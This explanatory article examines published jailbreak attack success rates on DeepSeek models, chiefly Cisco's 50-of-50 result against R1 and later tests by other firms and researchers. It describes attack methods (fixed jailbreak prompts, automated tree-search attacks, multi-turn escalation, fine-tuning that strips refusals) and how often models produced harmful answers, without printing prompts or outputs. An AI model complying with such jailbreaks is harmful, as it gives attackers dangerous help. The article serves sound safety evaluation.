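# Jailbreak attack success rates on DeepSeek models in independent tests

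## What an attack success rate is, and which DeepSeek models were tested

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering, and made it available for anyone to download. Within weeks, security firms began publishing tests of how often R1 would help with something it ought to refuse, such as a crime. University researchers and a US government centre also tested R1 and later DeepSeek models. Most of these tests produce a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), which the networking company Cisco reported as 100% for R1.

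An attack success rate depends on the model, but just as much on what the testers asked, how they asked it and what they counted as an answer. Anyone using the figure therefore needs to know how the testers produced it.

### How testers produce a rate

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. A direct request is a harmful request stated plainly, with no attempt to get around that training. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Wu, Li and Ni, 2025) similarly defines jailbreaks as inputs crafted to get past a model's safeguards and draw out harmful output. If a model already answers the direct request, a jailbreak that gets the same answer has achieved nothing, but it is still usually counted as a success.

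The rate itself is a simple fraction:

ASR = requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer ÷ requests tried

Cisco describes the attack success rate as the percentage of "behaviors" for which it found a jailbreak, so a lower rate is better. Each behavior is one harmful request on the list Cisco used.

In an imaginary test, a tester chooses ten requests, four about breaking into computers, three about fraud and three about spreading false news. She first sends each request directly. The model refuses nine and answers one, so the success rate without an attack is 10%. She then sends each request again, combined with the same prewritten jailbreak text. The model refuses three and supplies what was asked for in six. In the remaining reply, it starts as though it will comply but gives only useless generalities. She counts this reply as a failed attack because her rule requires a reply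 to contain the substance of what was requested. Six successes out of ten requests give an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%, which is 50 percentage points higher than the rate without the jailbreak.

The denominator in this example is the number of requests, which stays at ten however often she tries each one. Suppose she sends every request three times, and six of the thirty attempts succeed, spread over four different requests. The ASR is 4 out of 10, or 40%, when counted by request, as in the formula above, and 6 out of 30, or 20%, when counted by attempt. Both figures are correct, so a reader who sees a percentage without an explanation needs to know which one it is.

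Our tester made five choices along the way, and so does everyone who publishes a rate:

- the requests, meaning which harmful things to ask for and how many of them;
- the attack, or the decision to use none;
- the attack budget, which is the number of attempts, queries or turns allowed for each request;
- the grader, the person, program or model that decides whether a reply counts as a success for the attacker;
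- the target configuration, the exact system under attack: model version, host, system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation), reasoning mode and any filters.

Target configuration is the item readers most easily overlook, because people speak of "testing DeepSeek" although the same model sits behind at least three different targets. According to an entry of 13 November 2026 in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company's own app and website run a safety component alongside the model. From that date, developers who reach the model through DeepSeek's programming interface (API) can set an optional parameter that checks both the input and the output and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. Someone who downloads the model and runs it on their own machines has only the filters they add themselves.

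### Three classes of attack

Testers have used attacks of very different strength on DeepSeek's models. A fixed jailbreak prompt is a prewritten text that the tester reuses unchanged with many requests, as in the example above. An adaptive attack revises its wording after seeing the model's replies, usually with a program that searches for a version that works. Cisco, for example, ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm against R1. A multi-turn attack spreads the attempt over several messages in a conversation, so no single message has to contain the whole request.

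These classes can overlap. For example, a multi-turn attack is adaptive if the attacker writes each message in response to the model's last reply, and fixed if the attacker sends the same messages in the same order every time. The direct request is the baseline against which all of them are compared.

### The public lists of requests

Testers often take their requests from a public benchmark, so they don't have to write their own and others can see what they asked. HarmBench, which appears most often below, is a set of harmful requests and graders published in 2024 for comparing attacks and defences. According to Cisco, it has 400 behaviours in seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation, illegal activities and general harm.

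Wu and colleagues count 510 behaviours in HarmBench, but 110 of these are requests that come with an image, leaving 400 that can be used to test a text-only model. If a text-only test cites the figure 510, it is worth checking which requests the testers ran.

Wu and colleagues also sort the behaviours by subject, into seven domains, and by function. The functional types are standard requests, which stand on their own; contextual requests, which come with background material; and copyright requests, which ask the model to reproduce protected text. A rate over the whole of HarmBench counts reciting a song lyric the same as explaining how to break into a network, so it can differ from a rate over the standard requests alone for reasons that have little to do with danger.

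Besides its set of requests, HarmBench includes 18 attack methods and a training procedure intended to strengthen refusals, according to Wu and colleagues. "Tested the model on HarmBench" may therefore mean that someone used all of it or only some of the requests. Cisco picked 50 of the requests at random and chose its own attack algorithm.

Two other benchmarks address weaknesses of a bare list of harmful requests. JailbreakBench, as Wu and colleagues describe it, pairs harmful requests with benign ones and keeps a running leaderboard of models. A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless, and the benign requests, which cover similar subjects, would expose this. StrongREJECT focuses on grading. It supplies a set of forbidden requests and scores replies on how specific and convincing they are, as well as on whether the model refused. The wandering reply in the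 ten-request example would score little or nothing, whereas a grader that only looked for refusals would have counted it as a success.

### The DeepSeek releases

The dates below come from DeepSeek's change log. DeepSeek's *Transparency* page, a short list of its published models, gives the same dates for V3.2 and the first release of V4. "Open-weight" means anyone can download the model's parameters and run it. "Optional" in the last column means the user can switch reasoning on or off.

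| Release | Date | Open-weight | Reasons before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Six models distilled from R1 | 20 January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Yes | Optional |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | Not stated in the change log | Optional |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Yes, by a secondhand account | Optional |
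| V4 Pro, preview | 24 April 2026 | Yes | Optional |
| V4 Pro, general release | 13 August 2026 | Yes | Optional, with adjustable effort |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | Yes | Optional |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | Yes | Optional |

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and modification, and expressly invited others to train on its outputs. DeepSeek itself used R1's outputs to train six smaller "distilled" models, starting from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. Cisco gives the distilled models' sizes as 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, against 671 billion for R1. They carry R1's name and are much easier to run, but they are different models, so an attack success rate measured on one of them does not apply to R1.

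R1-0528 is named after its release date. DeepSeek (2025) described it as an update with better benchmark scores and fewer hallucinations (confident false statements), and published its weights.

The numbering then appears to go backwards, from R1 to V3.1, because DeepSeek had been running two lines, a chat model (V3) and a reasoning model (R1), which its API offered under separate names. With V3.1, DeepSeek (2025) merged the two into a single model with a thinking and a non-thinking mode. A comparison of R1 with V3.1 therefore has to specify the mode, since each mode is a different target. The same holds for every later release in the table. DeepSeek also released a revision called V3.1-Terminus on 22 September 2025, a week before V3.2-Exp, to address faults that users had reported, such as the mixing of Chinese and English.

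The evidence that the weights are open is weakest for the two V3.2 models. DeepSeek's change log lists both as API upgrades and gives no download or licence for either. 4o4 AI, a website that covers AI releases, includes V3.2 in a comparison of open-weight models by size, but this is weaker evidence than a notice from the developer.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in two stages, starting with a preview in April 2026. A copy of DeepSeek's announcement in Releasebot's *Deepseek Release Notes* lists a thinking and a non-thinking mode. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government centre that tests AI models, evaluated V4 Pro that month. CAISI (2026) described it as open-weight and ran it on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends. The evaluation covered capabilities such as mathematics and software engineering and contains no jailbreak rates.

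DeepSeek (2026) announced the general release on 13 August, with a choice of low, high or maximum reasoning effort. According to NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model, DeepSeek published the new weights the same day under a separate file name. The preview and the general release therefore have different weights, and a test from spring 2026 applies only to the preview.

DeepSeek does not say in its note on V4 Pro how much changed between the preview and the official version. The smaller V4 Flash went through the same two stages, and according to DeepSeek's note on that model, the official version kept the preview's architecture and size and differed only in its post-training. Developers normally teach a model what to refuse during post-training, so an update can raise or lower the ASR without changing the architecture.

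The latest release is V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) called the smallest model of a new architecture family. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported that its weights were available under the MIT licence. An update followed on 17 October, and it changed only the weights, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its software. The change log listed no V4.1 Pro as of its 13 November 2026 entry, so V4 Pro was still the newest Pro model.

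DeepSeek reuses its API names, so a name alone does not identify the model tested. Between January 2025 and July 2026, "deepseek-reasoner" pointed successively to seven models: R1, R1-0528, V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp, V3.2 and V4 Flash. In August 2026, "deepseek-v4-pro" switched from the preview to the general release without users changing anything. DeepSeek also announced that it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September, but it dropped the plan after users objected and kept V4 Pro running. The API name and test dates together are usually enough to identify the model, and testers who ran downloaded weights can name the exact file.

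## Reading one result: Cisco's 50 out of 50 against R1

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, Cisco reported that an automated attack had got the model to answer all 50 harmful requests in a test. The testers came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. They also attacked five models from American developers, and R1 had the highest attack success rate of the six.

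| Model | Developer | ASR | Successes out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% | 32 | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 | 15–40% |

The intervals in the last column indicate how far each rate might be off because the testers tried only 50 requests. Cisco did not publish these intervals, which are calculated from the counts as explained below.

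Claude's rate was almost certainly 36%, although ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives 26% for both Claude and o1-preview. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a range of 36% to 96% for the models other than R1 and o1. Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini account for the higher rates, so the 36% must be Claude's. ITPro's own breakdown also fits 36%. It has Claude at 87.5% on cybercrime and at an average of 26.24% on the other categories. Seven successes in eight cybercrime requests make 87.5%, and eleven in the remaining 42 make 26.2%, for a total of 18 out of 50, or 36%.

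### How Cisco ran the test

Cisco drew its 50 requests at random from HarmBench, which addresses the concern that the testers chose requests they already knew would work. It is less clear whether they sampled from all of HarmBench. Cisco's summary mentions six categories of harm, but its description of HarmBench mentions seven. The missing category may be copyright. The same team's later paper, discussed below, drew its 50 requests only from HarmBench's "standard" behaviours, which exclude the copyright ones. If the January sample came from the same pool, none of R1's 50 failures involved reproducing copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

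Cisco had 50 harmful requests, and its software searched for wording that would get R1 to answer each one. Some readers took the 50 to be a count of known jailbreak tricks. Dyos (2025), for example, wrote in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that the researchers had bombarded R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts.

The attack was therefore adaptive. Cisco did not publish the algorithm with the result, but it compared the work with its own earlier research, which *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes. In this method, one language model writes candidate jailbreaks for another and keeps revising them until one succeeds. The program discards unpromising candidates before sending them, which saves queries. Mehrotra and colleagues reported success on more than 80% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so Cisco's later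 86% against GPT-4o is about what one would expect from this kind of method.

SecurityWeek wrote that all of the jailbreak attempts against R1 had succeeded, but Cisco's 100% does not show that, because Cisco counted requests rather than attempts. For each request, R1 may have refused many candidates before the search found one that worked.

Cisco doesn't give an attack budget in attempts or queries, but it says the whole assessment cost less than $50. If that covers all six models, the 300 pairs of model and request cost under 17 cents each on average. If it covers R1 alone, the average is under a dollar per request. Either way the attack was cheap, but we can't tell from the cost how many attempts Cisco made.

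Cisco graded the replies with automatic refusal detection and had humans verify the jailbreaks. Elsewhere in the report it calls its validation "entirely algorithmic", so it is unclear what the human checkers did. HarmBench has its own grader, which *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes as a classifier trained to approximate human judgement, but Cisco does not mention using it. Cisco describes R1's failures as affirmative answers, which may contain little of use to a criminal. The human check should have caught such replies, but Cisco published no examples, and one reader asked for some in the comments.

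Finally, Cisco set the temperature of the target models to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one. Cisco calls this the most conservative setting and says it makes the results reproducible. A tester who resends a prompt will get much the same reply, so she can't simply repeat it until the model complies. Temperature has no separate control over refusals, so ITPro was mistaken in taking the setting to mean that the models were adhering to their guardrails as strictly as possible.

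### What 50 requests can establish

A perfect score on 50 requests does not prove that the attack would work on every request. If its true success rate against R1 were *p* across the whole pool from which Cisco sampled, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be *p*⁵⁰. That chance is about 61% for a true rate of 99%, about 8% for 95%, and about 0.5% for 90%.

The usual 95% interval excludes any true rate that would give a result this high or higher, or this low or lower, less than 2.5% of the time. If R1's true rate is *p*, the chance of 50 successes in 50 attempts is *p*⁵⁰, which equals 2.5% when *p* is 92.9%, so the table gives a range of 93% to 100%. The other rows apply the same rule to less extreme counts. These are Clopper–Pearson intervals, also called exact because they use the binomial probabilities directly instead of a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate near 0% and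 100%.

Sampling error can't reasonably explain the difference between R1 and o1-preview, because the lowest plausible attack success rate for R1 is 93% and the highest for o1-preview is 40%.

Cisco's test gives no evidence that R1 is weaker than Llama. Llama's confidence interval runs from 86% to 99.5% and covers most of R1's. If Cisco put the same 50 requests to every model, as its description suggests, then 48 of them succeeded against both models and the other two succeeded only against R1. If the models were equally weak, each of those two requests could have gone either way, and both would favour the same model half the time by chance.

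GPT-4o falls in between. Its interval also overlaps with R1's, by about a percentage point, but overlapping intervals don't show that two rates are equal. On the same assumption about shared requests, the two models differed on seven, and R1 did worse on all seven. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, about once in 64 tests. This is reasonable evidence that R1 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o with this attack, though the evidence that R1 was easier to jailbreak than o1-preview is far stronger.

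Rates for single categories are much less certain. If Claude's 87.5% on cybercrime means seven successful attacks out of eight, its interval runs from 47% to 99.7%. ITPro reports that R1 was equally vulnerable in every category. This must be true of a model that failed on every request, but with so few requests per category, the test could easily have missed real differences.

All these intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of requests. A different attack or a stricter grader could move a rate well outside its interval, and the follow-up work provides an example.

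### What Cisco left out, and what the follow-up added

Four things that a reader would need in order to interpret or repeat the R1 result are missing from Cisco's report:

- the full algorithm, for which Cisco gives only a general description and the comparison with its earlier work;
- the attack budget, without which nobody can tell whether R1 gave way at the first attempt or the hundredth;
- R1's rate on direct requests;
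- the host, and with it the system prompt and any filters.

The missing direct-request rate is probably the biggest limit on interpreting the 100%. If R1 refused nearly all 50 requests when asked plainly, its training had taught it to recognise them and the attack defeated that training. But if it answered half of them without the attack, much of the 100% has nothing to do with jailbreaking. Cisco's figure is compatible with either fault.

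One reader asked in the comments for the detailed procedure so that others could reproduce the test. Cisco had promised a follow-up on the algorithm, which appeared as a research paper, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). Cisco (2025) described the paper as expanding on the R1 evaluation in its roundup of AI threats for February. The paper sets out an automated search that scores how close each candidate jailbreak came to working, whereas earlier methods mostly recorded only success or failure. All five of its authors are among the six people Cisco credits for the January report. Sabbaghi and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 and released their code.

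The paper gives much of the detail missing from the report. Sabbaghi and colleagues again sampled 50 requests, but stated that they came from HarmBench's standard behaviours. They used HarmBench's own grader and checked every proposed jailbreak by hand to remove false positives. Their search ran for 15 rounds with 16 streams of candidate prompts, or about 240 candidates per request. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, which a closed service may not provide. For such cases, they ran the search with a stand-in model and then tried the resulting prompts on the target.

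They report 100% on DeepSeek, as before, and 56% on o1-preview, up from 26% in January. The 56% is 28 successes out of 50, with an interval of about 41% to 70%, just above the January interval of 15% to 40%. The same research group tested a model of the same name on the same number of requests from the same benchmark both times. The requests may have differed, and OpenAI may have changed something on its side, but the most likely explanation is a stronger attack, since developing one was the purpose of the paper.

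We can't assume the January test used the paper's settings, because identical settings should not have produced such a different rate for o1-preview. The January budget is therefore still unknown. R1 was weaker than o1-preview under both attacks, but the size of the gap depended on the attack. It was 74 percentage points in January and 44 in the paper. R1 was already at 100% in January, so a stronger attack could only narrow the gap.

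When an attack succeeds on every request to R1 and nearly every request to Llama, both rates are too close to 100% to show which model is easier to break. A weaker attack, or a count of the queries needed for each success, might reveal a difference. The ranking of models can also depend on the method. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's Conley and Chang (2026) ranked a set of closed models by single prompts and again by multi-turn conversations, and got two different orders.

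### Which model to compare R1 with

Cisco wrote that R1's 100% attack success rate contrasted starkly with other leading models, which had shown "at least partial resistance". Llama had resisted only two of the 50 requests. Readers noticed this at once, and one commented that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better than R1. CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”* also said R1 was not considerably worse than those two, though it was far behind o1.

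A good reply on Cisco's behalf is that o1-preview is the right comparator for R1. Cisco's report pairs them as the two reasoning models in the test, and R1 had attracted attention because its performance rivalled o1's. A company that wanted a reasoning model in early 2025 might well have been choosing between them, and it would have learned little from the fact that Llama, which is not a reasoning model, was also easy to jailbreak. R1 did far worse than o1-preview, failing on 50 requests against 13, at temperature 0 and with an attack that cost very little. The follow-up found the same order with a stronger attack and a better-documented grader. An adaptive attack is also a fair choice, because a determined criminal will not give up after one refusal.

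This seems right as advice to someone choosing between the two products, but it is weaker as a comparison of the models themselves. o1-preview was available only as a service, so any filters OpenAI ran alongside it would have helped keep its rate down. R1 could be downloaded without any such filters, and Cisco doesn't say which setup it attacked. Some of the 74-point gap may therefore reflect the surrounding service.

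Cisco also had a commercial interest in the result. It recommends that companies add third-party guardrails, and its AI Defense product uses testing similar to the method in the report. This interest is a reason to want the missing details, but it doesn't make the count of 50 less credible. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Dyos's request for comment.

### Whether DeepSeek's training explains the result

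Beyond measuring the attack success rate, Cisco suggested that the low-cost way DeepSeek trained R1 "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named three techniques: distillation, reinforcement learning, and having the model check its own chain-of-thought. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs, and chain-of-thought is the working that a reasoning model writes out. DeepSeek had reportedly trained R1 for about $6 million, and Cisco argued that training it so cheaply had made it less safe.

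Testing this would require running the same attack on two versions of a model that differ only in their training. Cisco tested only one DeepSeek model. Its report mentions R1-Zero, which DeepSeek reportedly trained purely with reinforcement learning before refining it into R1 with supervised learning (training on worked examples). Cisco could have compared R1 with that model or with DeepSeek's chat model V3. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from R1's high rate which part of its training was responsible, or whether any part was. ITPro also noted that no direct evidence linked the training techniques to the result.

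The results for the other models Cisco tested count against the claim that R1's training methods made it vulnerable. Llama 3.1 405B is not a reasoning model and did not go through DeepSeek's training programme, yet its attack success rate was statistically indistinguishable from R1's. A model can evidently be this easy to jailbreak without the methods that Cisco blames. The other reasoning model, o1-preview, had the lowest rate of all. The more weight one gives o1-preview as the proper comparator, the harder it is to argue that training a model to reason makes it easier to jailbreak.

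Distillation is the least convincing of the three suggested causes. Cisco uses the word for how the smaller models were made, but training those models on R1's outputs did not change R1. The claim would make more sense if Cisco meant that R1 was trained on the outputs of another company's model. ITPro reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's outputs, but Cisco does not describe that kind of distillation.

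Research on reasoning models in general doesn't settle the matter. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which OpenAI published ten days before Cisco's report, found that letting a model do more computation before answering made it more resistant to attack in many settings, though not all. Later evidence is more favourable to Cisco. Nolan (2025), in *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, reported on a joint study from Anthropic, Oxford and Stanford which suggested that reasoning could make a model easier to exploit. Both findings could be true, since extra reasoning may help a model to recognise some attacks and expose it to others, but neither shows what happened with R1.

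A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put little work into teaching R1 to refuse. A reader suggested this in a comment on Cisco's report, objecting that "compromised" implied the training methods had damaged safeguards that might never have existed. The difference between R1 and o1-preview would fit this explanation. Sabbaghi and colleagues note that OpenAI had used human-written and adversarial examples to improve the alignment of the o1 family, so o1-preview's low rate may be due more to that extra training than to how the two companies taught their models to reason.

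Cisco's hypothesis is still plausible in a weaker form, in which a developer that spends less on training also spends less on safety. If reinforcement learning itself erodes refusals, other developers who use it should have the same problem. But if DeepSeek did too little safety training, it could add more in a later release without changing the rest of its method. Cisco's data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

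Cisco later described the work more modestly. In the announcement of its annual AI security report, reproduced in Security MEA's *Cisco Introduces 2025 State of AI Security Report* (2025), it said the R1 research demonstrated that traditional jailbreaking techniques can work even on reasoning models. The test does support that claim, which doesn't depend on any assumption about how DeepSeek trained the model.

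## Other early tests of R1 and its distilled models

Besides Cisco, other security firms, the research organisation FAR.AI, and researchers in Canada and China tested DeepSeek's new models in early 2025. Their evidence ranges from four demonstrations to thousands of graded replies. Some testers attacked R1 itself, and others its distilled models.

### Distilled models under DeepSeek's name

Qualys, a security company, tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025) introduces the results as an analysis of DeepSeek's "flagship reasoning model" and identifies the distilled model only further down.

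Qualys ran two tests on it. In the first, its software put questions from 16 categories to the model, and another language model judged the replies. The model failed 61% of 891 assessments. The questions appear to have been asked plainly, without a jailbreak, but many did not ask for anything harmful, so the 61% is not comparable to the usual success rate for direct harmful requests. The categories include factual errors, legal information and encouraging people to rely too much on AI, as well as illegal activities and self-harm. The model did best on sexual content and worst on "misalignment", which Qualys defines as deviation from intended behaviour.

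In the other test, Qualys made 885 attempts with 18 fixed jailbreak types, about 49 for each, and 58% of the attempts succeeded. This is a rate per attempt, whereas Cisco reported a rate per request. If Qualys tried each request with several of the jailbreaks, its rate per request could be well above 58%. Bachwani doesn't give the number of different requests or say whether the same language model graded this test. The drop from 61% to 58% doesn't mean that the jailbreaks made the model safer, since Qualys asked it different things in the two tests.

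*Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes its target only as one of the most popular and largest of the distilled models. The team tried three multi-turn methods in seven scenarios and reported high success rates, but it gave no percentage and no number of conversations. When a first reply was too general to be useful, the researchers sent further messages, as a real attacker would, so the number of turns depended on how the conversation was going.

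Unit 42 added that it had no reason to believe the web-hosted versions would respond differently. They might have, because DeepSeek's own service ran its full-size models, not a distilled one, and could add filters.

Wu and colleagues revised their HarmBench comparison in May 2026 under the title *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*. Its introduction calls for a direct comparison of R1 with the GPT models, but it too tested distilled DeepSeek models instead of R1. The five distilled models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues ran seven attack methods and graded the responses with HarmBench's classifier. GPT-4 Turbo refused more consistently than the distilled models, which partly withstood some automated attacks but were more susceptible to prompts written by people.

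That pattern may hold for the distilled models, but the paper is a poor guide to R1. Wu and colleagues contrast GPT with DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each input. R1 has this design, but the Llama and Qwen models behind the distilled versions do not, so it can't explain these results. The paper also cites all 510 HarmBench behaviours, although only 400 of them suit text-only models. Its success rates for TAP, an automated attack, are the same as those it gives elsewhere for another, GCG-T, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

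### Enkrypt AI's ratios and the rates behind them

Enkrypt AI, another security firm, compared R1 with OpenAI's o1 in *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025). On R1, 45% of the harmful-content tests succeeded. The ratio in the title implies a rate of about 4% for o1.

Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) gives R1's rate in five categories, along with ratios to three other models. Dividing each rate by the matching ratio gives the approximate rates for those models:

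| Category | R1 | o1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | 4% (11×) | 18% (2.5×) | 7.5% (6×) |
| Insecure code | 78% | 17% (4.5×) | 62% (1.25×) | 31% (2.5×) |
| Chemical, biological and cyber questions | 13% | 4% (3.5×) | 6.5% (2×) | 4% (3.5×) |
| Toxic language | 6.7% | 2.7% (2.5×) | 1.5% (4.5×) | About 0% |
| Biased output | 83% | Similar to R1 | Similar to R1 | 28% (3×) |

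Comparing percentage points instead of ratios changes which results look serious. R1 was 4.5 times as likely as GPT-4o to produce toxic language, but the difference was only about five percentage points. For insecure code, the ratio was just 1.25, but the difference was about 16 points, and GPT-4o produced such code in most of the tests. When the weaker model's rate is already close to 100%, the ratio also shrinks as the stronger model's rate rises. Cisco's rates of 100% for R1 and 26% for o1-preview give a ratio of less than four, although R1 did far worse in that test than in Enkrypt's.

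Enkrypt doesn't give the number of tests in any category, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. Its 45% could be 9 successes out of 20 or 450 out of 1,000. The harmful-content methods include fixed and adaptive forms, but Enkrypt doesn't report their results separately or name the grader. It calls the target DeepSeek-R1 without giving a size or host. Enkrypt labels the chemical and biological category CBRN, which normally stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but defines it as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

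### Four demonstrations, and a score that is not a rate

Adversa AI's *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025) reports on four jailbreaks that the firm tried on seven models. All four worked on R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi 1.5 and an experimental reasoning version of Google's Gemini Flash 2. Three worked on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max, and none worked on o1, o3-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Adversa's four out of four is much weaker evidence than Cisco's 50 out of 50, though both are 100%. Even if the four requests were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 40% to 100%, and Adversa chose them itself. Each jailbreak was also paired with a different request, so the results can't show whether the jailbreak or the request made the difference. The number of attempts varied too, with Gemini needing two requests in one demonstration. Adversa's text also disagrees with its results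 table. For one attack, the text lists two of the seven models as failing and the table lists four. For another, the text lists four and the table lists three.

The firm says that its assessment is not an exhaustive ranking and was meant to show how differently models react to different approaches. The demonstrations do show this, but they offer less support for the contrast between the US and China in the title, because Google's model did as badly as R1.

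FAR.AI's test is the only one in this group that tried the same jailbreaks on both the full R1 and a distilled model. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested about a dozen jailbreaks on R1, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They graded the replies with StrongREJECT, a benchmark introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). That paper argues that many published success rates near 100% overstate how harmful the replies were.

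StrongREJECT produces an average harmfulness score, not an attack success rate. A score of 0.5 could mean that a model fully answered half the requests and refused the rest, or that it gave a half-useful answer to every request. Murphy and colleagues published their jailbreak scores as a chart and concluded that R1 seemed "somewhat less robust" than the other models, though the differences varied a lot by jailbreak. R1 differed most from the other models on non-violent crimes, a category that includes fraud, vandalism and cybercrime.

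They also found that StrongREJECT can overstate success. One of the strongest attacks uses a language model to rewrite each request, which sometimes made a harmful request nearly harmless. The target model then answered the rewritten request, and the grader still gave the reply a high harmfulness score.

The same work also reports a harmfulness score of over 80% for a different kind of attack. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) four models on harmful questions and answers with a jailbreak phrase attached. The only DeepSeek model among them was the distilled 70B, not the full R1. Before this training, all four refused almost every direct request, and the highest score was 6%, for Gemini. Afterwards they seldom refused. The result shows how easily someone with access to a model's training can remove its refusals, but it does not measure how often a prompt alone would get past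 the distilled 70B.

### R1 compared with V3

Other researchers made the comparison with V3, DeepSeek's chat model, that Cisco had left out. The better model depends on which test one consults.

Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, tested the full versions of both. They wrote a benchmark called CNSafe, with 3,100 cases in Chinese and English, based on a Chinese government standard for generative AI services. GPT-4o and a Qwen model graded the replies, and people checked a sample. The cases are direct requests, although Ying and colleagues call the share of unsafe replies an attack success rate. Averaging the four categories for which they give figures produces these rates:

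| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 9.3% | 12.9% |
| R1 | 22.5% | 62.2% |

The paper's introduction describes R1's average rate as "30.4% higher" than V3's, while the results section gives 31.25%. Both figures are differences in percentage points. R1's average across the two languages is 42.3% and V3's is 11.1%, which matches the 31.25 figure. A relative increase of 30.4% would have put R1's rate at only about 14.5%.

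The reported gap of 21.7% between English and Chinese is also in percentage points, and it averages two very different results. V3's attack success rate was less than four points higher in English than in Chinese, and it was slightly lower in one category, commercial misconduct. R1's rate was almost 40 points higher in English, so R1 accounts for almost all of the gap. Ying and colleagues also rank R1 as safer than QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, but the 22.5% they use for R1 is its Chinese average.

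The rates can't substitute for HarmBench results. One of the four categories is violation of "core socialist values", which covers inciting terrorism and ethnic hatred but also subverting the state, so some replies that fail under the Chinese standard would be unremarkable elsewhere.

Ying and colleagues then made 1,000 jailbreak prompts from a sample of the cases by having a language model rewrite the requests and experts review them. People graded all the replies. With these prompts, R1's attack success rates were typically 80–90% in Chinese and 85–95% in English. V3's were higher still, reaching 95–100% in many categories, although V3 had been safer than R1 without jailbreaks.

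This reversal does not fit well with Ying and colleagues' explanation that R1 is less safe because it shows its reasoning. R1 also shows its reasoning under jailbreak attacks, yet it did better than V3 in that test. It shows its reasoning in Chinese too, where its rate of unsafe replies was 13 points higher than V3's rather than 49. Visible reasoning may contribute, but isolating its effect would require testing one model with and without it.

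Cisco's test did not show how much of R1's high rate was due to the jailbreak, and comparing these two sets of rates helps answer that. In Chinese, R1 gave unsafe replies to less than a quarter of the direct requests but to most of the jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks defeated refusals that R1 would otherwise have made. In English, it already gave unsafe replies to most of the direct requests. The comparison is approximate because the jailbreaks covered only some of the categories, but R1 seems both to have refused too few direct requests and to have been vulnerable to jailbreaks, in different proportions in each language.

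Researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom got more favourable results for R1. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) asked the full R1 and V3 risky questions in Chinese, without jailbreaks. R1 refused 67.6% of them and V3 59.8%. None of R1's replies counted as harmful, against 0.43% of V3's. The percentages fit a set of 463 questions, in which 0.43% would be two replies, so the difference in harmful replies means little. The difference in refusals, about 36 questions, is more substantial. V3 did better on separate multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, answering 84% correctly against R1's 71%, but a model that fails to recognise a risk in such a question may still refuse to help with it.

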